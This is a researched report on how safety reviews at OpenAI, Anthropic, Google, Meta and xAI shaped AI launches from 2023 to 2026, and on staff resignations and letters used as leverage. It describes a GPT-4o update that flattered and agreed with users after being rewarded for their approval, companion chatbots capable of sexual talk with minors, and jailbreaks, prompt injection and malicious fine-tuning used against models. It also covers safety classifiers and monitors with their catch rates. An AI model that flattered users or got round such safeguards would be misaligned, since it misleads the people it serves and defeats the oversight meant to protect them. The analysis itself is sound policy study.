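In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from several months to "just days". TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or as outside testers. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one person who was testing a model at the time called the approach "reckless". No law in Britain or the United States required OpenAI to spend longer on the tests.

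The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the six months of testing for GPT-4 with the days allowed for o3, a successor to o1. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the six months included work to improve GPT-4, while o3's testers seem to have been describing only the time they had for their evaluations. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI attributed part of the reduction in testing time to automation, which can complete in an hour a test that once took a person a week.

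Automation does not resolve two of the report's other criticisms. The first concerns *fine-tuning*, the further training of a model on specialised material. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models on, for example, biological data to find out how dangerous they could become if someone else did the same. According to the Financial Times, the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said "the public deserves to know" if the company was not keeping its commitment, Outsource Accelerator reported. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for such tests and that it was open about its methods.

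Former staff also objected that OpenAI often tested *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved before training had finished, and then released a later version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may usually be true, but confirming it requires testing the final model. The outside testers who examined GPT-4 in 2022 had also worked with a version earlier than the one OpenAI released.

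METR's assessment of o3 and the smaller o4-mini gives the newspaper's anonymous sources some support. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR wrote that it had tested the models "in a relatively short time" with only simple supporting software, and that it expected they could score higher with more effort. METR depends on OpenAI's cooperation for early access, so it had little reason to complain without cause.

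Its remark about effort also explains why shortening tests tends to make a model look safer. A tester looking for a dangerous ability tries different instructions, tools and training until the model succeeds or the tester runs out of ideas. With less time, the tester is more likely to miss an ability the model has than to find one it lacks. A safety team with a reassuring result then has no grounds to ask for a delay.

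### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or distressed. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update, but the company released it because users seemed to like it, rather than to meet a deadline.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives an unusually frank account of how that happened. Engineers had combined several changes that looked good individually. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the training that had limited flattery.

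Before launching an updated model, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and experienced staff chatted with it to see how it felt to use. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

The automated tests and the A/B test looked good, although none of the automated tests required for launch measured sycophancy. But some of the staff who had chatted with the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite what it called these testers' "subjective flags", and later described this as "the wrong call".

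*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a more specific warning. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version every day, a measure that had become important to the product team. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

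According to OpenAI, by contrast, testers worried mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it in the formal test results. The difference matters because discounting a vague unease is easier to forgive than ignoring people who had correctly identified the fault. In both accounts, OpenAI heard the testers' concerns and overruled them to launch the model. This broke no rule, because the testers' opinion was only one of the things the company considered.

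Users complained at once. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began restoring the version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also too sycophantic. Altman had said so publicly, but the company did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases suggest that a chatbot's personality can be a safety matter, which OpenAI's launch process had not fully accounted for, although they cannot be attributed to an update that lasted only a few days.

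OpenAI then changed its rules, promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. This would apply even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI did not announce who would decide whether a doubt was serious enough, and the pressure to please users soon returned. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer and safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year.

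### Launches without a safety report

A rushed launch can also delay the system card, which Google calls a model card. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a card. The company had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a safety report for every major release more powerful than existing models, and it had made similar promises at the Seoul summit in 2024.

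A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that the documents had still not appeared a week later. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. That year OpenAI had also published the card for Deep Research, its tool for compiling reports from the web, weeks after releasing the tool.

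A missing card is not evidence that Google skipped any tests, and there is no other evidence that it did. But publishing the card after launch removes a small source of the safety team's power. If a launch has to wait for the card, the people who write it can delay the launch by refusing to describe an unfinished test as complete.

OpenAI gave a different explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that a spokesperson cited the new framework's focus on severe harms and on launches that might cross a capability threshold, as well as a 2023 statement that OpenAI would give priority to testing models more powerful than any then available. In effect, OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not dangerous enough to need a report, much as Altman had argued that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review by the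 joint board with Microsoft.

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, then ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 in the role of a financial adviser. It found the model three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic or allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells this kind of testing, and its first trials used instructions written for the older model. It got better results after spending four or five hours writing new ones. A financial chatbot that wanders off topic also falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Still, a safety report could have given this kind of information to customers who were about to switch models.

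Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether a model like GPT-4.1 needed testing, but he complained that OpenAI had backed away from an earlier commitment without clearly saying so. His complaint seems fair, because a company that exempts a model under a published rule should be able to announce the exemption on launch day.

### Meta's companions for minors

Safety staff at Meta seem to have lost an argument about what the product should be, and more time for tests would not have helped them. In early 2024 the company released AI companions, chatbots that take on a character and can act as a friend or romantic partner. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved access for minors although safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Reuters based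 this on internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against Meta.

Meta staff were especially worried about romantic scenarios between adults and people under 18. One employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the company's generative AI leaders had resisted. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Zuckerberg rejected those controls but also opposed "explicit" conversations with minors.

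Employees wrote these messages at the time, which makes them better evidence than what former staff tell a reporter years later. But none of the documents in the filing are messages or memos by Zuckerberg, according to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. His views appear only secondhand, and employees sometimes invoke a chief executive's wishes to win an argument. The state also chose which documents to file, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused it of "cherry-picking" to paint an inaccurate picture.

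New Mexico later won a $942 million judgment that includes five years of supervised reform, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The case covered child safety across Meta's platforms, so the judgment alone does not confirm what happened with the companions.

If the documents are accurate, the chief executive overruled part of the safety staff's advice. This happened a year before Meta published a safety framework. That framework dealt with catastrophes, so even after it was published, staff who objected to a romantic chatbot for teenagers could not have used it to stop the launch.

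### Grok

The evidence about Musk's company xAI is weaker, though the complaints are harsher. In the spring of 2025, xAI asked employees who helped shape the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and other disturbing content. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that this alarmed some of them. The newspaper obtained a copy of the waiver and two former employees confirmed receiving it, so the waiver itself is well documented. But it shows only what kind of product xAI was preparing to build, and a company might also need staff to look at such material to filter it out.

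CNN reported in January 2026, in a story carried by KEYT, that staff had repeatedly raised concerns with Musk about inappropriate content from Grok. One source said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had objected at a recent meeting to restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Around the same time, three members of xAI's small safety team, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. According to The Decoder, a former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. The "zero safety" remark must be an exaggeration, since xAI employed a safety team, but several people who spoke to different outlets describe Musk's attitude in much the same way.

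They do not describe a specific launch that safety staff reviewed and advised against. It is therefore unclear whether Musk overruled a review, xAI launched without one, or safety staff had too little standing for the question to arise. Any of these would fit xAI's published framework, which did not clearly give anyone authority over launches.

Users had meanwhile been making sexualised images of real women and of children with Grok. The public outcry led xAI to restrict it, which the internal complaints apparently had not done. In January 2026 xAI first limited image generation and editing. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. The block applied to paying subscribers too.

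## Why reviews usually changed launches instead of stopping them, 2024 to 2025

Most of the safety objections known to have had an effect in 2024 and 2025 changed a launch without stopping it. OpenAI offered a voice-cloning tool to about ten developers instead of a hundred, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. This was partly because executives wanted to launch, and partly because of how companies test models, what options they have besides approving or blocking a launch, and what testers can prove.

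### Starting with fewer users

A company with doubts about a model can release it to a few people first and give more people access later. This makes blocking a launch entirely hard to defend, because a colleague can nearly always suggest a smaller launch that addresses most of the objection.

OpenAI narrowed the release of Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI built it in late 2022 and already used it for ChatGPT's preset voices. Letting customers copy any voice was riskier, since a fraudster could pose as a relative or get past a bank's voice check. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had planned to give the tool to as many as 100 developers but reduced the number after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. About ten developers had it when OpenAI announced a preview in March 2024.

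OpenAI set no date for a wider release and wrote that it would decide later "whether and how" to offer the tool at scale (quoted in FlowingData, 2024). For people outside the trial, a limited release with no end date has much the same effect as a block, though the company never has to announce a block. OpenAI credited outsiders with the change, so it is unclear how much its own safety team contributed.

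OpenAI both delayed and staged the release of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, which it had demonstrated with GPT-4o in May 2024. It had planned to give the feature to a small group of paying subscribers in late June. On 25 June it announced that it needed another month, partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, according to 9to5Google (2024). OpenAI planned to extend access to all paying subscribers in the autumn, depending on safety and reliability checks, OODA Loop reported.

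OpenAI also said it was improving the user experience and preparing its servers for millions of users. Outside experts were still testing the voice features in late June, so the safety work was probably unfinished on the original date. OpenAI did not say which of the three jobs took longest.

### A worrying test leads to more safeguards

Under most safety frameworks, a company can launch a model with a dangerous ability if it has adequate safeguards. When testers find such an ability, engineers therefore have to work on the safeguards, and the launch can go ahead when they finish.

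Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how one team tested the model for dangerous abilities and a separate team criticised the first team's report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safeguards the model needed. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to biological weapons, and several outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had seen.

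Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, then the Responsible Scaling Officer, said the company wanted to "bias towards caution", as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. They were designed to resist *jailbreaks*, ways of wording a request that get around a model's safety training. Anthropic offered rewards for reporting jailbreaks and paid one researcher $25,000 for a method that defeated all the safeguards at once, then fixed the weakness. To protect the model's weights from theft, it put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could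 leave its systems.

Anthropic did not report a delay to Opus 4 or give an earlier planned launch date. It had a head start on the stricter safeguards because, after launching Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to prepare them for its next top model whether or not they proved necessary, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The safeguards required extra computing, and their classifiers blocked some harmless requests by mistake. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told Perrigo while the company was finishing the work.

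In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) argues that Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something like its safety framework. Karnofsky advised the company on the framework and led its 2026 rewrite. He says that preventing jailbreaks required help from busy people in many departments, and that a public goal made it harder for them to put the work off. He has an interest in showing that the framework achieved something, but he admits he is unsure whether this goal deserved all the effort. If he is right, the prospect of missing a public standard changed the launch months before anyone had to consider stopping it.

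### Objections settled early

Safety staff usually start work long before executives make the final decision. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 during training, including some without safety training, and gave executives the scores from all of them. Its experts also reported faults to the engineers, who corrected them in later versions. A fault corrected before the final decision is no longer a reason to object to the launch, so counting only formal refusals misses much of a safety team's influence.

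Some of that influence comes from having to justify changes in public. Anthropic had published a report explaining why its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate. When staff later proposed changing how the classifiers worked or exempting a customer from them, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the decision in the report's next update. According to Karnofsky, this discouraged changes that would have increased risk.

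Early involvement has a drawback. People who have spent months building a safeguard may find it hard to conclude, a week before launch, that it doesn't work. Anthropic reduces this problem by having a second team criticise the first team's report, although both teams work for the company that wants to launch.

### What an objector has to prove

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It could research a question across many websites, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI treated the agent as having reached the High threshold in biology, as its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had recommended. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was a first for the company.

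OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But OpenAI's earlier models had come close to the threshold, and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that small improvements could together push its models over the threshold, even if no single one looked important.

The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on a set of hard virology questions. It did worse on two other tests, but the agent had apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it and had begun to answer after about 15 seconds instead of doing long research. Seven other experts found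 that it could save a trained researcher days of work but made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

These results could be used to argue for or against a High rating. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. At either company, testers only had to show that the danger was plausible to get stronger safeguards. To stop the launch, they would have had to show that the new safeguards were too weak, which is much harder.

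OpenAI's figures illustrate the difficulty. When biology experts tried to get dangerous information out of the agent, its training alone made it respond safely 88 percent of the time. A monitor that checked its answers caught 84 percent of the dangerous material in a separate set of difficult cases. If the two protections failed independently, roughly 2 percent of such attempts would succeed. The true figure could be much higher, because a request that gets past one AI system may well get past another. It could be lower, because OpenAI chose these cases to be hard. An attacker would also need many successful answers over weeks or months, and OpenAI could ban the account in that time. The SAG found the safeguards sufficient, and anyone who objected would have had to explain why a small and uncertain failure rate was still too high.

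OpenAI did change how it launched the agent. It monitored all the agent's traffic for biological misuse and added protections against misuse by trained experts, which its High threshold did not cover. To stop hostile web pages from extracting users' private data, it also switched off the agent's memory and restricted its internet access when running code. OpenAI reported no delay. It had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year, and it soon gave its next flagship, GPT-5, the same precautionary rating.

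Outsiders disagreed about how much this precaution was worth. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof of danger. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the launch, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls that a High rating requires, and that outsiders could hardly test such a claim anyway. Both points are fair, because OpenAI took a real precaution but also judged for itself whether it was enough.

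More research does not necessarily settle whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after Opus 4 launched, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the model's biological risk was high. When neither side can prove its case, the company tends to launch as planned.

### Saving a refusal for when it matters

A safety team that blocks a launch has trouble proving afterwards that it was right, because its colleagues can see the lost sales but not the harm that the block prevented. If a competitor then releases a similar model and nothing terrible happens, the team will find it harder to win the next argument.

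Karnofsky argues that safety measures that burden a company heavily but reduce risk only slightly can turn staff against safety work in general, and that people who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. A reviewer who expects to work with the same product managers on the next launch therefore has good reason to ask for changes before resorting to a refusal.

A severe penalty for failing can also distort the tests. Karnofsky wrote that while Anthropic was still committed to pausing if its safeguards fell short, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He had a reason to stress the commitment's faults, since he was defending his choice to remove it, but his admission is also unflattering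 to Anthropic, his employer.

The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the others. It is largely one senior adviser's reasoning, and no reviewer in the launches described here is known to have lost influence by blocking too much. Outsiders would struggle to find such a case, since a company can just stop inviting a reviewer to meetings.

### Why OpenAI waited with its open-weight model

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and run it on their own computers. OpenAI had planned to release it in June, but Sam Altman postponed it for a reason unrelated to safety. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports that he did so because the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing".

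On 11 July Altman postponed the model again. He wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model on 5 August (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The second delay lasted 18 to 22 days, depending on the day originally planned.

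OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model is the clearest safety delay of the period, because the company said which week it had planned to release the model and gave safety as its only reason for the delay. The delay was probably easier to win because the usual compromises do not work for open weights. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 GPT-4o update within days when it turned out to flatter people, and it could monitor ChatGPT agent's conversations and ban dangerous users. It cannot withdraw a model, monitor its use or ban users once strangers have copies of the weights, and they can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated" in a post quoted by The Decoder (2025). A trial with a few users is risky too, since any of them could pass the weights on.

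When a company plans to let others download a model, someone arguing for a delay can point out that it would last a few weeks, while a mistake would be permanent. If the model will run only on the company's own computers, an executive can reply that staff will fix any problem after the launch.

Waiting also cost OpenAI little income, because it does not charge people to run gpt-oss on their own computers. ActuIA suggested the delay might also help OpenAI position the model against growing competition. That is possible, but Altman had openly given a product reason for the first delay, so he had little need to invent a safety reason for the second.

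### Training a model to do its worst

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes the company's tests of gpt-oss. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is of little use if attackers can remove the refusals, so the researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call *malicious fine-tuning*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

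The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none of them, with little loss of ability. They then trained it in biology by having it answer expert questions using a web browser. They also used o3 to insert errors into real laboratory instructions and trained the model to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

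The researchers compared the altered model with o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory work. In tests they ran with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with a browser. In simulated computer networks, it completed no attacks without hints. The extra hacking practice hardly helped, mostly because the model had general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

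OpenAI had earlier halved, roughly, some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data as a precaution, but this seems to have achieved little. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and which OpenAI trained without that reduction.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from open models but did not significantly advance what such models could do. They acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better. But they did not give competing models the same malicious training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

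The worst-case version of gpt-oss scored below the High threshold, but it was about as capable as one of the earlier models that OpenAI had described as "on the cusp" of High. OpenAI had used that description in July, when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as dangerous. It could respond to the agent's borderline result by adding monitors. It could not rely on monitors after releasing open weights, so it had to decide whether a borderline model was safe enough to release, and it decided that it was. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

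They wrote that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. They did not date the tests, so it is unclear which ones staff ran during the extra three weeks, or whether the review changed anything in the model. No public evidence connects the extra three weeks to either of the two delays that Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, later described in court.

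### Effective review, or a launch never in doubt

On a favourable reading, these launches show safety work going well. Staff find problems early, engineers fix them, and people get a useful product with less risk. A block would mean something had gone wrong months before. Karnofsky writes that he and METR wanted companies to work harder on safeguards, and never promoted safety frameworks mainly as a way to bring about a voluntary pause. Anthropic did work harder on safeguards for Opus 4.

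A less favourable reading is that safety staff could negotiate the terms of a launch but could not stop it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Opus 4, which is consistent with a company changing its requirements to keep a launch date, though it may have been able to meet the old standard too. Karnofsky also wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or greatly slow its development because of such a policy. He was writing about development, so a company could still hold back a single model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos that April. But if senior staff expect the company to keep going regardless of test results, a threat to refuse is less persuasive.

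Counting blocked launches cannot show which of these readings is right, because both predict few. The count is also biased, since a company may never mention a model it abandoned.

The most useful evidence would come from launches whose safeguards were not ready on the planned date. The review had power over such a launch if the company waited, but not if it weakened the requirement or went ahead anyway. To tell which happened, one would need to know the planned date and the requirement as it stood before the test results came in. A record of refused requests would also help, because a team that wins only the requests that are easy to meet has much less power than one would think from its list of successes.

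By that standard, the open-weight delay favours the more generous reading, but OpenAI lost little by waiting. Voice Engine also favours it, although it was a side product that ChatGPT didn't need. The flagship models, Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, are harder to judge. Their safeguards were ready, or their makers judged them ready, when the companies wanted to launch, so neither company had to show what it would have done if they weren't.

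## Resignations, open letters and leaks as leverage, 2023 to early 2026

Staff who have no right to stop a launch can still harm a company that ignores them. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and when a respected one leaves in anger, colleagues may follow and recruits may go elsewhere. Leaked documents can also give a regulator or a court a reason to investigate. These methods have changed who runs OpenAI and what its employees may say in public, but it is much harder to find a launch that they changed.

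### When a threat to leave works

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond when an organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and try to change it, which he called *voice*. The two can work against each other, because voice loses force when the most valuable members have left. But Hirschman also thought a sufficiently spectacular exit came close to voice.

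*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turned the idea into a game between a citizen and a government that has taken something from her. The game also fits a researcher at an AI company. Suppose the company gains 1 by launching a model over the researcher's objection and *L* by keeping the researcher. The researcher gets *E* from leaving and 0 from staying and keeping quiet. Protesting reduces the researcher's payoff by *c*.

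If the researcher protests, the company can give up the benefit of launching the model unchanged and keep the researcher, which is worth *L*. If it ignores the protest, it gets 1 + *L* when the researcher stays and only 1 when the researcher leaves. The company therefore gives way only when the researcher has somewhere better to go (*E* > 0) and is worth more to the company than launching the model unchanged (*L* > 1).

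Even then, the researcher may not bother to protest. If *E* is greater than 1 − *c*, leaving is better for them than staying and winning the argument. A researcher with an excellent offer from a rival may therefore have the least reason to protest, even though they may have the most power over a launch.

Few individuals are worth more to a company than a flagship launch, so a credible threat to resign usually has to be collective, and it has to come from people who are hard to replace. It also has to come before the decision, or while the company can still reverse it, because someone who has already left can no longer threaten to resign. Clark and colleagues set aside the difficulty of organising a group, which is considerable when a launch is days away. They warn that power is hard to observe. A company that expects a credible threat may change its plans before anyone makes one.

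AI researchers have been in a good position to make such threats. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes their early successes to a shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, a US military AI project. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The signers had a specific decision to influence because the contract was coming up for renewal. Later that year, two employees who opposed a different project were less hopeful about the method, which they called "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) points to some evidence that workers now resist military contracts less.

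### The staff letter that restored Altman

OpenAI employees made the most successful threat to resign from an AI company, in support of their chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday 20 November 2023, three days after the board removed him, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter said only that they "may choose to resign", as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported, but it also said they would act "imminently" unless all the directors stepped down. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, according to Fortune (2023).

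This threat met all the conditions. Microsoft's offer meant that almost the whole staff could leave at once, and OpenAI could not have replaced 97 percent of its employees. The directors could still reverse their dismissal of Altman, and they reinstated him.

The signers' own money was also at stake. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that OpenAI's commercial prospects made its employees' equity worth millions of dollars. The 2023 letter offered employees a way to protect that money, whereas threatening a walkout over a dangerous model would put it at risk. The letter's success is therefore weak evidence of how many people would sign one to delay a launch.

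There is no evidence that the letter changed any particular launch. It had a large but indirect effect on the company's rules, because most of the old board left and new directors oversaw whatever rules came next. The letter also publicly accused the directors of failing to provide evidence against Altman, which put them on the defensive. Much of their evidence, including the disputes over the joint safety board with Microsoft, became public only later.

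### Safety researchers leave OpenAI

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, soon after Ilya Sutskever did. The two had led its superalignment team, which looked for ways to control future AI systems far more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

OpenAI launched GPT-4o that month, but nothing public connects Leike's resignation to a change in that launch or any later one. He made his complaint public after resigning, when he could no longer threaten to leave. OpenAI then dissolved the superalignment team. Its board formed the Safety and Security Committee before the end of the month, and the departures may have hastened that, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Leike clearly affected public opinion, and reporters were still quoting his phrase in August and October.

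Others left more quietly. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, human-level AI remained. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his count does not cover everyone who tested current models. Some members of the superalignment team also continued similar work elsewhere in OpenAI. About fourteen people resigning separately over several months puts much less pressure on a company than the same number threatening to leave together before a launch.

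Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 on friendlier terms, and Altman commented on a draft of his announcement. Brundage had spent more than six years at the company and led its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how OpenAI and the world should prepare for human-level AI. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, he objected to growing restrictions on what he could publish and thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he did not work for an AI company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for human-level AI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this.

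Brundage did not ask for a change to any launch, and there is no sign that his exit produced one. The immediate result was that OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members to other groups. He gained the freedom to criticise the industry in public, which may be more useful over several years than another internal memo. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his new work, but he had not decided whether to accept because doing so might compromise his independence.

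In February 2026 several more people left AI companies with public statements. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a letter about pressure to "set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and opposed advertisements in ChatGPT in a New York Times article. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* doubted that departing employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" would slow anything down. That is a fair criticism of Sharma's letter. Hitzig's objection was specific, but OpenAI was already introducing the advertisements when she announced it, and there is no evidence that the company withdrew them in response.

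### Non-disparagement terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later described these as lifetime agreements in a court declaration. According to Fortune (2025), he also accused Altman of lying to employees about how much Altman knew about the practice. By then Markov had joined Anthropic, a rival, but he told Fortune that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money by helping a lawsuit against the company.

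The exposure of these terms did not change any launch that outsiders know of, but OpenAI said in response that it was removing some of the more onerous language from its agreements. This made later warnings easier, because former staff had less to fear from describing what they had seen. The exposure also damaged Altman's reputation among people who had worked for him. Markov was one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in April 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

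On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

Platformer found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint to The New York Times. He said some staff believed Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this but later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, so the complaint was better founded than it looked. But he made it about a year and a half too late to affect the test.

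No launch is known to have changed because of the letter, and it had no clear effect on OpenAI's own rules. The company already had an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns and, after the Vox report, had promised to soften its agreements. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited the letter in its discussion of legal protection for whistleblowers. Platformer's writer expected readers to see in the letter whatever they already believed about AI safety, and its lack of detail gave sceptics little reason to change their minds.

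### ChatGPT's adult mode

The best candidate for a launch that internal protest helped to stop is a feature rather than a model. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults from that December. He was confident that OpenAI could keep minors out and presented the plan as a way to "treat adult users like adults". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, he had not told his staff about the announcement in advance. When critics objected, Altman defended the decision in another post on X (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

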